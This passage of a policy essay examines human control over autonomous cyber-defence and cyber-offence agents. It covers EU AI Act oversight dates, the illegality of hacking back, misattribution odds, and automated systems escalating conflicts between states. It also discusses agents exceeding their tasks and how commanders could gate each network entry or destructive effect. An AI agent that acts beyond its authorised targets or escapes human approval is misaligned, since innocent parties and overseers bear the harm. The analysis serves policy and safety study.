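A defensive agent that cuts a substation off from the network falls between the two, because its purpose is security but its mistakes could affect the power supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bases a system's safety function on the purpose its provider intends. A vendor that sells the agent purely as a security product therefore has a good argument that Article 14 doesn't apply, even if the agent could disrupt the grid. The payroll firm's agent clearly falls outside this category. So does an agent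 that only guards a hospital's network, because hospitals are not on the list of infrastructure. A medical device that contains AI may still be high-risk for other reasons.

The July regulation also postponed the rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

| Systems | Date the high-risk rules apply |
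|---|---|
| Listed uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

No operator of a defensive system therefore has to comply with Article 14 yet. A weaker duty already applies, and it covers security products too. The Act originally required firms that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but since July they have only had to take measures to help their staff learn about it. A training course for the night analysts would probably satisfy that duty, even if nobody tested whether they could stop a bad action.

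The Act does not cover military systems. So neither the American directive nor the European law requires anyone to approve the actions of a typical defensive agent, and firms must rely mostly on contracts, general law and official advice. In Britain, the most direct statement on the subject is an NCSC post in which Dave Chismon calls for a person to be accountable for defensive actions. This is advice, not law, and a firm could follow it by naming the person who answers for each pre-authorisation.

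### Acting on somebody else's systems

In the payroll case, the clerk's data went to an outside server. Blocking that server's address mainly affects the firm, but logging in to delete the stolen files affects the server's owner, who may be another victim of the same intruder, such as a dental clinic.

Caitríona Heinl, a policy researcher in Singapore, examined the use of autonomous agents for such "active" defence in a paper in *2014 6th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, the proceedings of a meeting held by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCD COE). Heinl drew on a legal analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the analysis, using decoys and cutting an infected computer's connection to the attacker seemed lawful, but breaking into another organisation's server to change its data was generally illegal, even during an attack. A company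 that traced an attack through a chain of computers in several countries might break the law in each of them.

Misattribution, or blaming the wrong party, is a greater danger here than on the firm's own network. Suppose the system must correctly judge that the server holds the stolen data, that the attacker controls it and that nobody else depends on it. If each judgement is 90% reliable and the errors are independent, all three will be right 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so more than a quarter of the strikes would rest on at least one mistake. Heinl cites a warning from the security specialist Dmitri Alperovitch that automated retaliation carries too high a risk of hitting an innocent party.

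It is also less clear who would answer for the mistake. Heinl describes Alessandro Guarino's analysis, which treated an autonomous agent as a tool like any other under existing international law. Even so, it was unclear whether a state would always be responsible if its agent exceeded its task, because the agent's creators might not have known which system it would target or how. Guarino suggested mandatory watermarks in agents' code so that investigators could identify the agents. Heinl doubted that anyone could enforce this, since the states and criminals of most concern would have no reason to comply.

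A government that wants to strike back faces further conditions. In the same volume, the international lawyer Oona Hathaway explains the law of countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The injured state must first identify the state responsible. It must then normally demand an end to the conduct, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may skip some of these steps in an emergency. Its response must be necessary and proportionate. An official who authorised an automatic response in advance could hardly know which state would be responsible or what would be proportionate.

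Hathaway also argues that a countermeasure must not amount to a use of force, even in reply to a minor use of force. In Hathaway's view, states have to absorb some small attacks, because an unlimited right to retaliate would produce an endless exchange that could get out of control. Other lawyers have been more permissive, as Hathaway acknowledges.

Automation could start such an exchange by accident. Suppose two states each have a system that disables the source of any attack, and a criminal uses a hacked computer in the second state to attack the first. The first state's system disables that computer. The second state's system detects this as a foreign attack and disables its source in turn. The two governments may be in a dispute before anyone in either has read an alert. CNAS (2025), the think tank whose earlier analysis Heinl drew on, warns that fully automated attacks would make it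 harder for people to de-escalate.

Defending one's own systems can also affect other countries. In an invented example from Yazdinejad and colleagues, an agent protecting an electricity grid isolates part of a substation's network and unintentionally disrupts the supply of a neighbouring country, which may think the disruption was hostile. UN discussions of cyber norms concern how states behave, but private companies run much of this infrastructure, so it is unclear who would owe the neighbour an explanation. The paper proposes agreed channels and prompt notice to neighbours, and its escalation rule would refer to a person any action that affects outsiders.

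That is a good precaution, but it conflicts with the paper's main example, in which the system has only milliseconds to isolate the substation, too little time for a person to approve the action. The operators on both sides of the border would have to agree on it beforehand, and the agent could then notify the neighbour as it acted.

### Approval of each offensive act

Most of the reasons for keeping a person in the loop apply to an attack on another state's systems. The people who would suffer from a mistake have not agreed to the risk. The attacking side may be unable to reverse the damage, or even find out about it. The decision may also call for political judgement, for example when an operation that was useful a few days earlier would now wreck a negotiation.

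The delay caused by human approval often matters less in offence than in defence, because the attacker chooses when to begin. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, the operator's review took at most about 14% of the time spent on one exploitation task, and the operators still broke into several organisations. Their victims regarded them as criminals, and they presumably kept these approvals for their own benefit.

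One argument against approving each act is that an attack consists of thousands of small steps. Nobody could have judged each of Claude's requests in the espionage campaign, for example. An approver who tried would soon be approving proposals without reading them, and would be an obvious person to blame afterwards. Approval is also impossible if the target network has no outside connection. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had to work on machines that its makers could not count on reaching, so they had to decide beforehand what it would do. Its spread to many computers outside its target shows how much people can fail to foresee when they decide in advance.

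In *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, a master's thesis at MIT, Wettstein (2025) favours more autonomy in these operations. Wettstein compares loitering munitions and jamming aircraft, and finds that the more autonomous and lethal weapons are, the harder they are to integrate into military operations. Wettstein rates Stuxnet and Conficker, a worm that infected computers worldwide, as low in lethality and low to medium in autonomy, and concludes that there is significant room to add autonomy.

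Low lethality is a reason to worry less about deaths, but it doesn't reduce the risk of attacking the wrong party or provoking a response. Two past operations also provide little evidence about future ones, particularly if the new agents choose their own targets.

Wettstein nevertheless considers the interface between people and the agent the central means of keeping control. The thesis demonstrates this in a simulated network, with separate interfaces for in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop control of the same autonomous system. A military could therefore change the amount of human control during an operation without building a new agent. The demonstration is a proof of concept and does not show that operators under pressure would catch an agent's mistakes.

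Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as one act. Approving every command the agent types is unworkable, but a person can usually approve each new network it enters and each effect it causes there, which are the decisions that matter most to outsiders. A commander could pre-authorise the steps in between, such as searching for files on a machine the agent already has permission to enter. The agent would have to wait for a person's approval before it moved to a machine with a different owner or destroyed anything.

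An agent may not know who owns the next machine. Separate software can restrict it to a list of permitted addresses, as long as the list is right. If the agent loses contact, the safest default is to stop, because delaying an attack by a day usually does the attacker little harm. During a war the delay might do great harm, and a commander could then reasonably authorise particular effects on a particular target in advance. The commander would have to answer for what the agent did there, including any damage that careful planners should have anticipated.
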